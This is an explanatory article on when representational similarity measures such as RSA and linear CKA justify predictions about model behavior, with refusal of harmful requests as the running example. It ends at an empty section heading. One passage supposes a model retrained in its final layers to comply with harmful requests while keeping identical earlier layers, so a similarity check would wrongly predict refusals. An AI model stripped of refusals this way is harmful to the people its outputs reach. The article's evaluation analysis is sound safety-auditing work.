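# When representational similarity justifies behavioral predictions about neural networks

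## Background: representations, similarity scores and behavior

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Representational similarity is the degree to which two networks, or a network and a brain, produce similar internal patterns when they process the same inputs. Neuroscientists use similarity scores to test computational models of the brain, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare networks that differ in size, training data or random starting weights. People often infer from a high score that the two systems will also behave alike.

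In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning and reported that closer internal agreement does not always bring better performance or more similar behavior. In one study they discuss, by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, models whose representations agreed either closely or very little with people's could learn new tasks from few examples, while models in between needed much more data.

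### Activations as points in a space

For each input, a layer produces one number, called an activation, per neuron (or "unit"). A layer with 4,096 neurons gives a vector of 4,096 activations, which is the representation of the input at that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Almost every similarity score starts from two such matrices, computed on the same inputs in the same order. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt, so the analyst has to pick a position, often the last token, or average over all of them.

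We can treat a layer's response to each input as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) characterize a representation by how these points are arranged, with some close together and others far apart. Later stages can easily treat inputs whose points cluster together as one group, and they cannot tell apart inputs that share the same point.

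*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways two networks can be similar: they may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information in their layers, or contain individual components that do the same job. Representational scores bear on the information in the layers and how it is arranged. Using them to predict behavior requires an argument that connects that information to the networks' outputs.

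### Why neurons do not match one to one

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can't be compared by matching neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. If you shuffle the neurons in a layer and shuffle their outgoing connections to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. Nothing makes two training runs with different random starting weights end up with the same order.

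Reordering the neurons does not fully solve the problem. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracies were nearly identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then matched each neuron in one network with its most correlated neuron in another. In the first layer, some neurons had a match with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best correlation was about 0.3. One explanation they offer is that networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and another uses five, the sixth has no counterpart even though both networks represent faces. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned the same subspace, but the individual neurons within it pointed in different directions.

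In larger networks such as language models, too, few neurons have close counterparts across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took five versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations in the other models exceeded a baseline from randomly rotated layers by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model were universal, and about 4% in the small one. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical text, so matching neurons can be informative where it works, but it leaves out nearly all of the network.

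### Second-order isomorphism and RSA

Psychologists had faced a version of this problem decades earlier, because they could not directly compare one person's mental image of a square with another's, or with the square itself. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing the relations among representations instead. The internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more similar to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for a match between the similarities among representations and the similarities among the things represented.

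Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, built a general method for neuroscience on this idea. They wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models, but there was no known correspondence between a model's units and a brain scanner's channels, so they described each system by the distances between its own responses and then compared the two sets of distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps.

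1. Present the same $N$ inputs to both systems and record the representation of each input, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in one system and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ in the other.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of representations and put the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance, $D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$. Another is one minus the correlation between the two vectors.
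3. Take the $N(N-1)/2$ distinct entries of each RDM as a long list and correlate the two lists.

An RDM is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, since every input is at distance zero from itself, so the comparison needs only half of the remaining entries. Its size depends only on the number of inputs. For the same inputs, a brain region with a thousand recording sites and a layer with 4,096 neurons give tables of the same shape, which can be compared without matching sites to neurons. The correlation in the last step can be ordinary (Pearson) or rank (Spearman), which compares only the order of the distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend rank correlation when there is no reason to expect distances in the two systems to be proportional.

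### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the comparison of neural networks and cites RSA as an inspiration. Statisticians had used the linear version of CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, and machine-learning researchers had developed kernel alignment in the 2000s to compare similarity functions.

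Where RSA usually starts from distances, CKA starts from similarities. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations from one layer and $Y$ the matrix from another, with inputs as rows, and subtract from each column its mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first layer, a large positive number where two inputs excite the same neurons in the same way. $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second layer. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long vectors: multiply them entry by entry, add up, and divide by the length of each. An algebraic identity gives the same number from smaller matrices whenever there are fewer neurons than inputs:

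$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations, multiplying them all by the same constant, or reordering the layer's neurons does not change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on a task with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different starting weights, then checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the same layer of another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression was right 45.4% of the time, and no variant of canonical correlation analysis, until then the usual tool, got above about 15%. On transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure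 did reasonably well and the gap largely disappeared. The result made CKA popular, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, describes it as the de facto standard in machine learning. However, the task tested only whether the measures could match corresponding layers, not whether they could predict a network's outputs.

RSA and CKA have separate literatures but are closely related. Williams (2025) showed in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that RSA on squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA if one centers the RDMs, so that their rows and columns sum to zero, and compares them by cosine similarity. Without centering, the cosine similarity between RDMs cannot reach zero in some settings. For three inputs in a two-dimensional space, Williams found a minimum of about one third,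 even when CKA is exactly zero.

### A worked example with four prompts

Two hypothetical networks, P and Q, each have a layer of two neurons and receive the same four prompts. Two of the prompts are harmful requests (H1 and H2) and two are harmless (S1 and S2). The prompts also differ in length and language.

| Prompt | Activations in P | Activations in Q |
|---|---|---|
| H1: harmful, long, English | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |
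| H2: harmful, short, French | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| S1: harmless, long, French | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| S2: harmless, short, English | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

In P, the first neuron tracks harm and the second tracks length. In Q, the first neuron tracks language and the second tracks harm. The squared distance between H1 and S1 in P is $(5-1)^2 + (3-3)^2 = 16$, and the other RDM entries are calculated the same way.

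| Pair | Distance in P | Distance in Q |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 4 | 4 |
| H1 and S1 | 16 | 20 |
| H1 and S2 | 20 | 16 |
| H2 and S1 | 20 | 16 |
| H2 and S2 | 16 | 20 |
| S1 and S2 | 4 | 4 |

Both networks place the harmful prompts close together and the harmless prompts close together, but they differ in which harmful-harmless pairs are furthest apart. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.88. The Spearman correlation is only 0.50, because ranking the values makes the step from 16 to 20 count as much as the step from 4 to 16.

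For linear CKA, subtract each neuron's mean. The harm neurons now take the values 2 and −2, and the length and language neurons take the values 1 and −1. In P, $X^\top X$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere; in Q, $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and 16. Harm, length and language are uncorrelated across the four prompts, so the only non-zero entry of $Y^\top X$ is the 16 where harm meets harm. The score is

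$$\frac{16^2}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+16^2}} = \frac{256}{272} \approx 0.94.$$

Different measures give similarity scores of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.94 for the same eight vectors. All three scores are correct, so "the similarity is 0.94" means little unless the measure is named. Linear CKA, for example, gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and here they vary far more along the harm direction than along the others.

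### Probes and stitching

Two other tools examine a layer's contents more directly. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful. If a linear probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the layer contains information about the label that a weighted sum of its neurons can extract. Kornblith and colleagues used linear probes to check their interpretation of CKA scores. In a network they had made eight times deeper than the original, the scores suggested that more than half of the layers were near-copies of the last one. The accuracy of probes trained on each layer supported this interpretation, because it stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

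In network P, a linear probe can easily decode harm and length. It cannot decode language, because the English prompts sit at opposite corners of a rectangle and no straight line separates them from the French ones. A linear probe would easily decode language in Q, even though this difference between the networks barely lowers their CKA score. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that, conversely, a classifier can separate two categories equally well in layers with very different geometries.

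Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small map, often a linear one. The later layers are the readout, the part that turns a representation into an output. Researchers train only the map and keep both networks' weights fixed. If the hybrid performs about as well as the second network did alone, the first network's layer contained the information that the second network's readout needed. Gurnee and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which linear maps could join different models with little loss in performance. Such results establish functional similarity in a limited sense, since they concern what a network could output with a suitable map. The first network's own readout may use the same layer differently.

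### Measuring agreement in behavior

Functional similarity in the stricter sense compares the outputs of two networks. For classifiers, Klabunde and colleagues distinguish soft predictions, the probabilities a network gives to each class, from hard predictions, the single class it picks. Refusal is a hard prediction with two classes, so one can compare two models by giving them the same prompts, labeling each reply as a refusal or not, and counting the prompts on which the labels match.

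The raw count misleads when one outcome is common. Suppose two models each refuse 95% of a set of prompts, and suppose their refusals are independent, so that knowing what one did tells nothing about the other. They will both refuse on 0.95² of the prompts and both comply on 0.05², which makes 90.5% agreement with no relationship at all. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare human raters:

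$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two refusal rates are $a$ and $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

For the two models that refuse 95% of the time, an observed agreement of 90.5% gives a kappa of 0, and an agreement of 95% gives $(0.95-0.905)/0.095$, or about 0.47. If both models refused 50% of the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. High refusal rates also narrow the range of possible agreement, since two models that each comply on 5% of prompts must agree on at least 90% of them. Kappa then depends on few cases, because each model complies on only about 26 of 512 prompts. It is sensible to report the refusal rates and the four underlying counts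 (both refuse, both comply, only the first refuses, only the second refuses) alongside kappa.

In the small example, suppose P's readout refuses when its harm neuron exceeds 3, so P refuses H1 and H2. Suppose Q's readout refuses when its language neuron exceeds 2, so Q refuses the English prompts, H1 and S2. They agree on two of the four prompts, as expected by chance, so kappa is 0. The linear CKA between the layers is still 0.94. Q's layer clearly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but Q's readout doesn't use that separation.

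### Models A and B

The next example is invented but more realistic in size. Model A is a language model, and its developers have studied its refusals of harmful requests at length. Model B is new. Each has 24 layers of width 4,096. An analyst runs 512 prompts through both models and computes linear CKA for all 576 pairs of layers. The best-matching pair scores 0.93, and the analyst concludes that B will refuse the requests that A refuses.

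Whether to believe this depends partly on what the 512 prompts were. If half were harmful and half harmless, one broad difference between the halves could produce most of the score, as it did in P and Q. That difference need not be harm, since harmful prompts may also be shorter than harmless ones or use different words. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experimenter looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, activity that tracks color will also appear to track ripeness. Pohl and colleagues also ask for evidence that later processing uses the information, a property they call functionality. For Model B, that means evidence that its refusals depend on whatever the two layers share.

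The CKA of 0.93 is hard to interpret on its own because it is the highest of 576 scores, and raw CKA can be well above zero for unrelated layers when there are more neurons than prompts. Readers also need the scores for other pairs of models and how well refusals agreed in each pair. If pairs with a CKA of 0.93 have a kappa anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the score can't be used to predict how well two models' refusals will agree.

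The prediction "B will refuse what A refuses" could mean that the two models have similar refusal rates, that they agree prompt by prompt on requests like the 512, or that they agree on kinds of requests nobody has tried yet. The analyst hardly needs a similarity score for the 512 prompts themselves. Computing B's activations already required running B on every prompt, and letting it finish its replies would have shown which ones it refuses.

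## Stating the claim, and what theory says similarity can guarantee

People use similarity scores to support at least five kinds of prediction, and each kind needs its own evidence.

- Two models agree on the inputs the analyst measured, such as the 512 prompts. This needs only both models' replies to those prompts.
- Two models agree on new inputs of the same kind, such as more prompts from the same source. The replies to the 512 prompts already give a good estimate. If A and B agreed on 95% of a random sample that size, the standard error would be about one percentage point. A similarity score helps only if it beats that estimate or costs less, for example when the behavior takes days to observe.
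- Two models agree under a shift, for example on requests in a new language or requests disguised as fiction. Agreement on the original prompts may not carry over. The analyst needs grounds for thinking that both models' decisions depend on the same features and will go on doing so, and then a test on several shifted sets of inputs.
- One model's geometry forecasts its own performance. Someone might predict that the further apart a model keeps harmful and harmless prompts, the better it will resist disguised requests. Testing this takes many models, with the geometry measured first and the performance afterwards.
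- One activation forecasts one output: this prompt's activation lies on the "refuse" side, so B will refuse this prompt. This needs a probe with known error rates on prompts outside its training set. A single score for 512 prompts can't distinguish one prompt from another.

The conclusion that B will refuse what A refuses is a prediction under distribution shift, because "what A refuses" covers all the refusals A's developers have studied, including those well beyond the 512 prompts. A narrower claim would be easier to test: "On new harmful requests from the same source as the 512, the refusals of A and B will agree with a kappa of at least 0.8." This specifies the inputs, the behavior and a result that would refute the claim. The right threshold depends on how the prediction will be used.

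Several recent theorems establish what does follow from similar representations. The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the readouts.

### Information that a readout can use

A layer can contain information that a given kind of readout cannot extract. In network P from the four-prompt example, the two activations together determine whether a prompt is in English or French, yet no linear readout can recover the language. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build their theory on a quantity that takes this into account. Choose a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Let $L_Z$ be the lowest average loss that any of them can reach when predicting a label from a representation $Z$, and let $L_0$ be the lowest loss without seeing $Z$. The usable information is the difference:

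$$\text{usable information} = L_0 - L_Z$$

The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability given to the correct label. For language in P, a linear predictor can do no better than 50–50 with or without the activations. Both terms are one bit, so the usable information is zero. A small nonlinear network could bring the second term close to zero, which would make nearly the full bit usable.

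Two layers are functionally similar for a label if neither adds usable information about that label beyond what the other provides. This is the limited sense of functional similarity that stitching tests. The layers are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the whole input beyond what the other provides.

Almudévar and Ortega score representational similarity by reconstruction. They find the allowed map that best predicts each layer's activations from the other's, and the score is the lower of the two shares of variance explained. It depends on which maps are allowed. For P and Q, after centering, the best rotation explains 60% of the variance, a rotation with rescaling 64%, an unrestricted linear map 80%, and a flexible nonlinear map 100%. The linear map can copy the harm neuron, which carries four fifths of the variance, but can't produce the other neuron.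 The nonlinear map can produce both, because harm and length together determine the language in those four prompts.

Enlarging the family of maps can never lower the score, so a high score under a flexible family may mean little. With 512 prompts and 4,096 neurons, even a linear map can usually reproduce B's activations from A's exactly, whatever the two layers contain, because it has more free coefficients for each of B's neurons than there are prompts. The analyst therefore has to fit the map on some prompts and score it on others.

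### Representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. Suppose an allowed map $\psi$ converts the first network's layer into the second's, so that $z_2 = \psi(z_1)$ for every input, and let $h_2$ be the second network's readout. Then

$$h_2(\psi(z_1)) = h_2(z_2).$$

Applying $\psi$ to the first network's layer gives exactly the second network's outputs, and applying the inverse of $\psi$ does the same in the other direction. This holds for any label that the input determines, including labels neither network learned to predict.

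The proof has three conditions. The map must be lossless, meaning exact and invertible, which a CKA of 0.93 does not establish. The networks must be deterministic up to the layer in question, so that the same input always gives the same activations. This is normally true of a language model reading a fixed prompt, even if it then samples its reply at random. The family of maps must also be closed under composition, meaning that applying two allowed maps in a row gives another allowed map. Linear maps meet this condition, but networks with exactly one hidden layer do not, because chaining two of them gives a deeper network.

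Two networks can behave the same way on a task without having similar representations, because they can keep the same task-relevant information and discard different details. One model might retain a prompt's language and another its length, while both retain whether it is harmful. The coarser the task, the less the two layers need to share. If two layers support the same distinctions among fifty categories of harm, they also support the same distinction between harmful and harmless, but the reverse may not be true. Refusal is a very coarse label, so two models can agree on it with quite different representations.

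To test the theory, Almudévar and Ortega compared 58 trained image classifiers from 14 architectures, on datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Their 314 pairs of models gave 12,459 layer-to-layer comparisons. For each comparison, they trained a stitching map and counted the layers as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of functional similarity. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores were functionally similar too, as the theory predicts.

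They paired convolutional networks only with convolutional networks and fully connected networks only with fully connected ones, and tested no transformers or language models. They also measured behavior by accuracy, and two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time may be wrong about different images. The equivalent for A and B would be finding that both refuse about the same number of harmful requests, which is weaker than finding that they refuse the same ones.

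In the experiments on fully connected networks, reconstruction by rotation and rescaling correlated closely with linear CKA ($R^2 = 0.94$) and with RSA (0.91). CKA is therefore a reasonable proxy for reconstruction when ranking pairs, but their scales differ. For example, P and Q have a CKA of 0.94 and a reconstruction score of 0.64.

Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. A layer's input can always be mapped to its output, by the layer itself, but the layer may discard information that no map back can restore. In the experiments, the gap between the two directions was most often near zero but was large for many pairs. Anyone who stitches network A's layer into network B's readout should therefore also stitch B's layer into A's readout and report the worse result.

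### The same outputs from different geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how far the outputs of a two-layer linear network determine its geometry. The network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. If we replace $W_1$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 M^{-1}$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, the changes cancel and every output stays the same, but the hidden representation becomes $Mh$. The pattern of distances between the inputs' hidden representations generally changes unless $M$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them.

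Braun and colleagues wrote down equations for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error and divided these weights into four types, according to what else they minimize.

| Solution type | What it minimizes besides training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map $W_2 W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
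| Minimum representation-norm | The squared sizes of the hidden activations and of $W_2$, added together | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The squared sizes of $W_1$ and $W_2$, added together | Fixed by the training data |

A network's hidden representations can be almost arbitrary even when its outputs are correct. In one task, the network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. In the minimum representation-norm solution for the same task, the similarity matrix reflected the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solution, it reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a geometry fixed by the data, and still get an imperfect RSA score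 because they minimize different norms.

Networks with the same hidden geometry can also compute different functions. Changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed changes the outputs but leaves the hidden layer identical. When Braun and colleagues moved the weights randomly among least-squares solutions, the RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones.

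These results extend beyond linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) described three operations that can change the hidden representation of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer without changing the function it computes. The operations are adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel or are zero, duplicating a neuron and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies, and, for some kinds of neuron, scaling the activation up and the outgoing weight down. In tests on small networks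 that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, some pairs of networks computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, while other pairs computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

### Why noise in the weights restricts the geometry

Separately trained networks often have similar representations, which is puzzling if so many geometries can produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be robustness to noise, but only to noise in the weights.

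Suppose first that noise $\xi$ is added to the input. The output changes by $W_2 W_1 \xi$, which depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. Replacing $W_1$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 M^{-1}$, for any invertible $M$, doesn't change the product, so all these networks are equally robust to input noise. Minimizing the effect of this noise selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden-layer geometry is almost arbitrary.

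Now suppose that noise disturbs the weights, adding $E_1$ to $W_1$ and $E_2$ to $W_2$. The change in the output is

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)x - W_2W_1x = W_2E_1x + E_2h + E_2E_1x.$$

The first term grows with the size of $W_2$ and the second with the size of the hidden activations $h$. The third does not depend on the original weights. The expected damage therefore depends on how the network's computation is split between its two layers. With suitably scaled noise, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected damage.

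A single hidden neuron shows why this fixes the geometry. Let its root-mean-square activation be $a$ and its outgoing weight $w$. Multiplying the activation by $s$ and dividing the weight by $s$ preserves the output, but the damage from noise becomes proportional to $s^2a^2 + w^2/s^2$, which is smallest when $s^2 = |w|/a$. If $a$ and $w$ are both 1, this sum is 2 at $s=1$ and about 100 at $s=10$. A robust network therefore can't stretch its neurons freely. It can still rotate the whole layer, but rotation does not affect RSA or CKA.

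Experiments on digit classifiers gave similar results. Versions of the network with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra neurons lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Without noise, all versions had the same test error, so good performance on new data doesn't show that a network has a task-specific geometry. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that minimizing error on a second dataset doesn't determine the geometry either.

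Their theory describes which solutions exist but doesn't predict which ones training finds. Ordinary training may well favor the restricted types. The digit classifier had a task-specific geometry when trained from small starting weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, pushes toward the minimum weight-norm solution. Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights makes the geometry unique in their nonlinear networks. The elephants are evidence that outputs alone do not determine geometry, but not that trained networks vary that much. The analyst comparing A and B would want to know whether they were trained and regularized similarly.

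### What a readout could do and what it does

These results are compatible with Almudévar and Ortega's. If one network has the hidden representation $h$ and another has $Mh$, a linear map converts either into the other without loss. The layers are functionally similar under linear maps even if their RSA score is low. If two networks share $W_1$ but differ in $W_2$, their hidden layers are identical, and either network could produce the other's outputs if it had the other's readout.

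Suppose two models have identical hidden vectors $h$ for every prompt, but the first refuses when $w \cdot h$ is positive and the second refuses when $-w \cdot h$ is positive. RSA and CKA are both exactly 1, yet the models make opposite decisions whenever $w \cdot h$ is nonzero. If each refuses half the prompts, kappa is −1. Stitching would not reveal this disagreement if the analyst judged the stitched network by how well it performs the second model's task, because the stitching map can reverse the sign.

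Suppose someone made B by copying A and retraining the last few layers so that the model complied with harmful requests. Every earlier layer would still match A perfectly. The analyst who searched all 576 pairs of layers for the best match would find a CKA of 1 and predict that B refuses harmful requests as A does, even though the retraining had removed those refusals.

The standard measures do have an interpretation in terms of readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers over many possible tasks. For linear CKA a simple version takes a few lines. Assign each input a random number as its label, with mean zero and variance one, and collect the labels in a vector $z$. Build a readout for the first layer by adding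 up its centered activations, each multiplied by its label. The readout's weights are $X^\top z$ and its outputs are $XX^\top z$. Do the same for the second layer, and average the inner product of the two sets of outputs over all random labelings:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(XX^\top z)^\top (YY^\top z)\right] = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

This average is the numerator of linear CKA. Refusal is only one of the labelings averaged, so two layers can agree well overall but poorly on refusal. The formula also uses readouts that an analyst would build from the layers, which need not resemble the ones the models use. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes RSA and CKA as measures of linear readout that were never intended to establish that two systems have the same mechanism. Finding out which features the models' own readouts use may require intervening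 on the activations.

### A guarantee for models that share a readout

If two models do use the same readout, close representations guarantee close outputs. Suppose that A and B each refuse when $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and that after alignment their representations of an input are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Then

$$|w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B| = |w \cdot (h_A - h_B)| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h_A - h_B \rVert \le \lVert w \rVert \varepsilon.$$

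The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The margin of A's decision is the distance $|w \cdot h_A - t|$. B can decide differently from A only on inputs where this margin is at most $\lVert w \rVert \varepsilon$. If $\lVert w \rVert = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the outputs differ by at most 1, so B must refuse a prompt that A scores 3 above the threshold, but it might comply with one that A scores 0.4 above.

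When the readouts differ, the bound gains a second term:

$$|w_A \cdot h_A - w_B \cdot h_B| \le \lVert w_A \rVert \varepsilon + \lVert w_A - w_B \rVert \, \lVert h_B \rVert$$

For the models with opposite readouts, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the second term is $2\lVert w \rVert \lVert h_B \rVert$, which is large enough to allow every decision to flip. The comparison of readouts has to use the same alignment as that of representations, so an analyst who rotates B's activations to match A's must also rotate B's readout.

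Real readouts are rarely a single weighted sum. If the best-matching layers are in the middle of A and B, about twelve more layers come between them and the output. The same argument works if we replace $\lVert w \rVert$ with the largest factor by which those later layers can magnify a difference between two activations, but that factor may be so large that the bound excludes nothing.

The guarantee also needs a limit on the distance for each input, and an average score doesn't provide one. If the root-mean-square distance between A's and B's representations is 0.1, the two could still be 0.5 or more apart on up to 4% of inputs, which is 20 of the 512 prompts. If those prompts are all of one rare kind, the models may disagree about every request of that kind.

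CKA has the same weakness. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that is +1 for half of the 512 prompts and −1 for the other half, and the corresponding neuron in another model is identical except that its sign is reversed on nine prompts. Linear CKA is then about 0.93, the same as for A and B. If both models used a readout that refuses when the neuron is positive, they would make opposite decisions on all nine prompts. Those nine might be the only prompts in the set that disguise a request as fiction. The score also doesn't limit how far apart the models can be on kinds of requests that aren't among the 512.

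*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that a linear CKA of $c$ limits the root-mean-square distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best rotation and a single rescaling. In general this limit shrinks only with the fourth root of $1-c$, so even a high CKA may not guarantee a small distance. For 512 prompts and a CKA of 0.93, the limit is at least 61% of the root-mean-square size of B's centered activations if the two similarity matrices differ in all 511 available directions. The actual distance may be much smaller, so it is better to measure it directly by fitting the rotation on some of the prompts and comparing the distance with the margin for each of the others.

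### Similar outputs without similar representations

The converse question is whether models with nearly identical outputs must have similar representations. If they must, a low similarity score would be evidence that two models behave differently.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the last layer of a class of models that includes language models such as GPT-2. These models give each possible output, such as the next token, a score called a logit, then convert the logits into probabilities. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the representation space, an invertible linear map converts one model's last layer into the other's.

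The conclusion fails when the probabilities are merely close, at least as measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each difference by how probable the output is. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean canonical correlation between their last layers, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001. This can happen because the KL divergence gives very little weight to very improbable outputs. A model that assigns "cat" nearly all the probability for an image must still place that image somewhere relative to "spaceship" and "chair", and two models can do so very differently while the KL divergence between them stays close to zero.

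They also found dissimilar layers in ordinary training. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between those layers was only 0.55. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one model and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they performed similarly but their outputs were not nearly identical.

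Comparing logits gives a better guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the average squared difference between two models' logits is small, their last layers are close to linearly related. The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no output's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and even then the squared logit distance can be as much as $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice. Agreement on refusals is far coarser than agreement on the probability of every token, so two models could refuse the same requests and have very different last layers.

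Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic about convergence. Their contravariance theory formalizes the idea that harder tasks leave fewer ways to solve them. If two networks are minimal (roughly, they have no redundant neurons) and an invertible linear map relates their final layers, then, except in special cases, the individual neurons in earlier layers must also match, up to rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work whether trained networks are close enough to minimal.

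Even so, their theory does not imply a high CKA. They give an example with two features that are uncorrelated and vary equally. One network has $M$ neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and the other network has the reverse. Each divides the outgoing weight of the repeated feature among its copies, so the two compute exactly the same function, and a linear map converts either layer into the other. Their raw linear CKA is

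$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

The score is 1 when $M=1$, 0.8 when $M=2$, 0.20 when $M=10$ and 0.02 when $M=100$. Counting each distinct feature once, however many neurons carry it, brings the score back to 1, but this requires knowing which neurons are redundant.

A high raw CKA is therefore more informative than a low one. A score close enough to 1 guarantees a good linear match between the layers, but a score near 0 may result only from differences in how many neurons each network uses to represent the same features. If the best-matching layers of A and B had scored 0.02 instead of 0.93, B might still have refused exactly what A refuses.

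## Choosing a similarity measure that tracks behavior

Linear regression would give a perfect score to the two networks with duplicated neurons, whose linear CKA was as low as 0.02. Stretching a layer along some directions lowers CKA but does not stop a regression from fitting. Before choosing a measure, an analyst therefore has to decide which changes to a layer matter for the behavior being predicted.

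### Changes that leave a score the same

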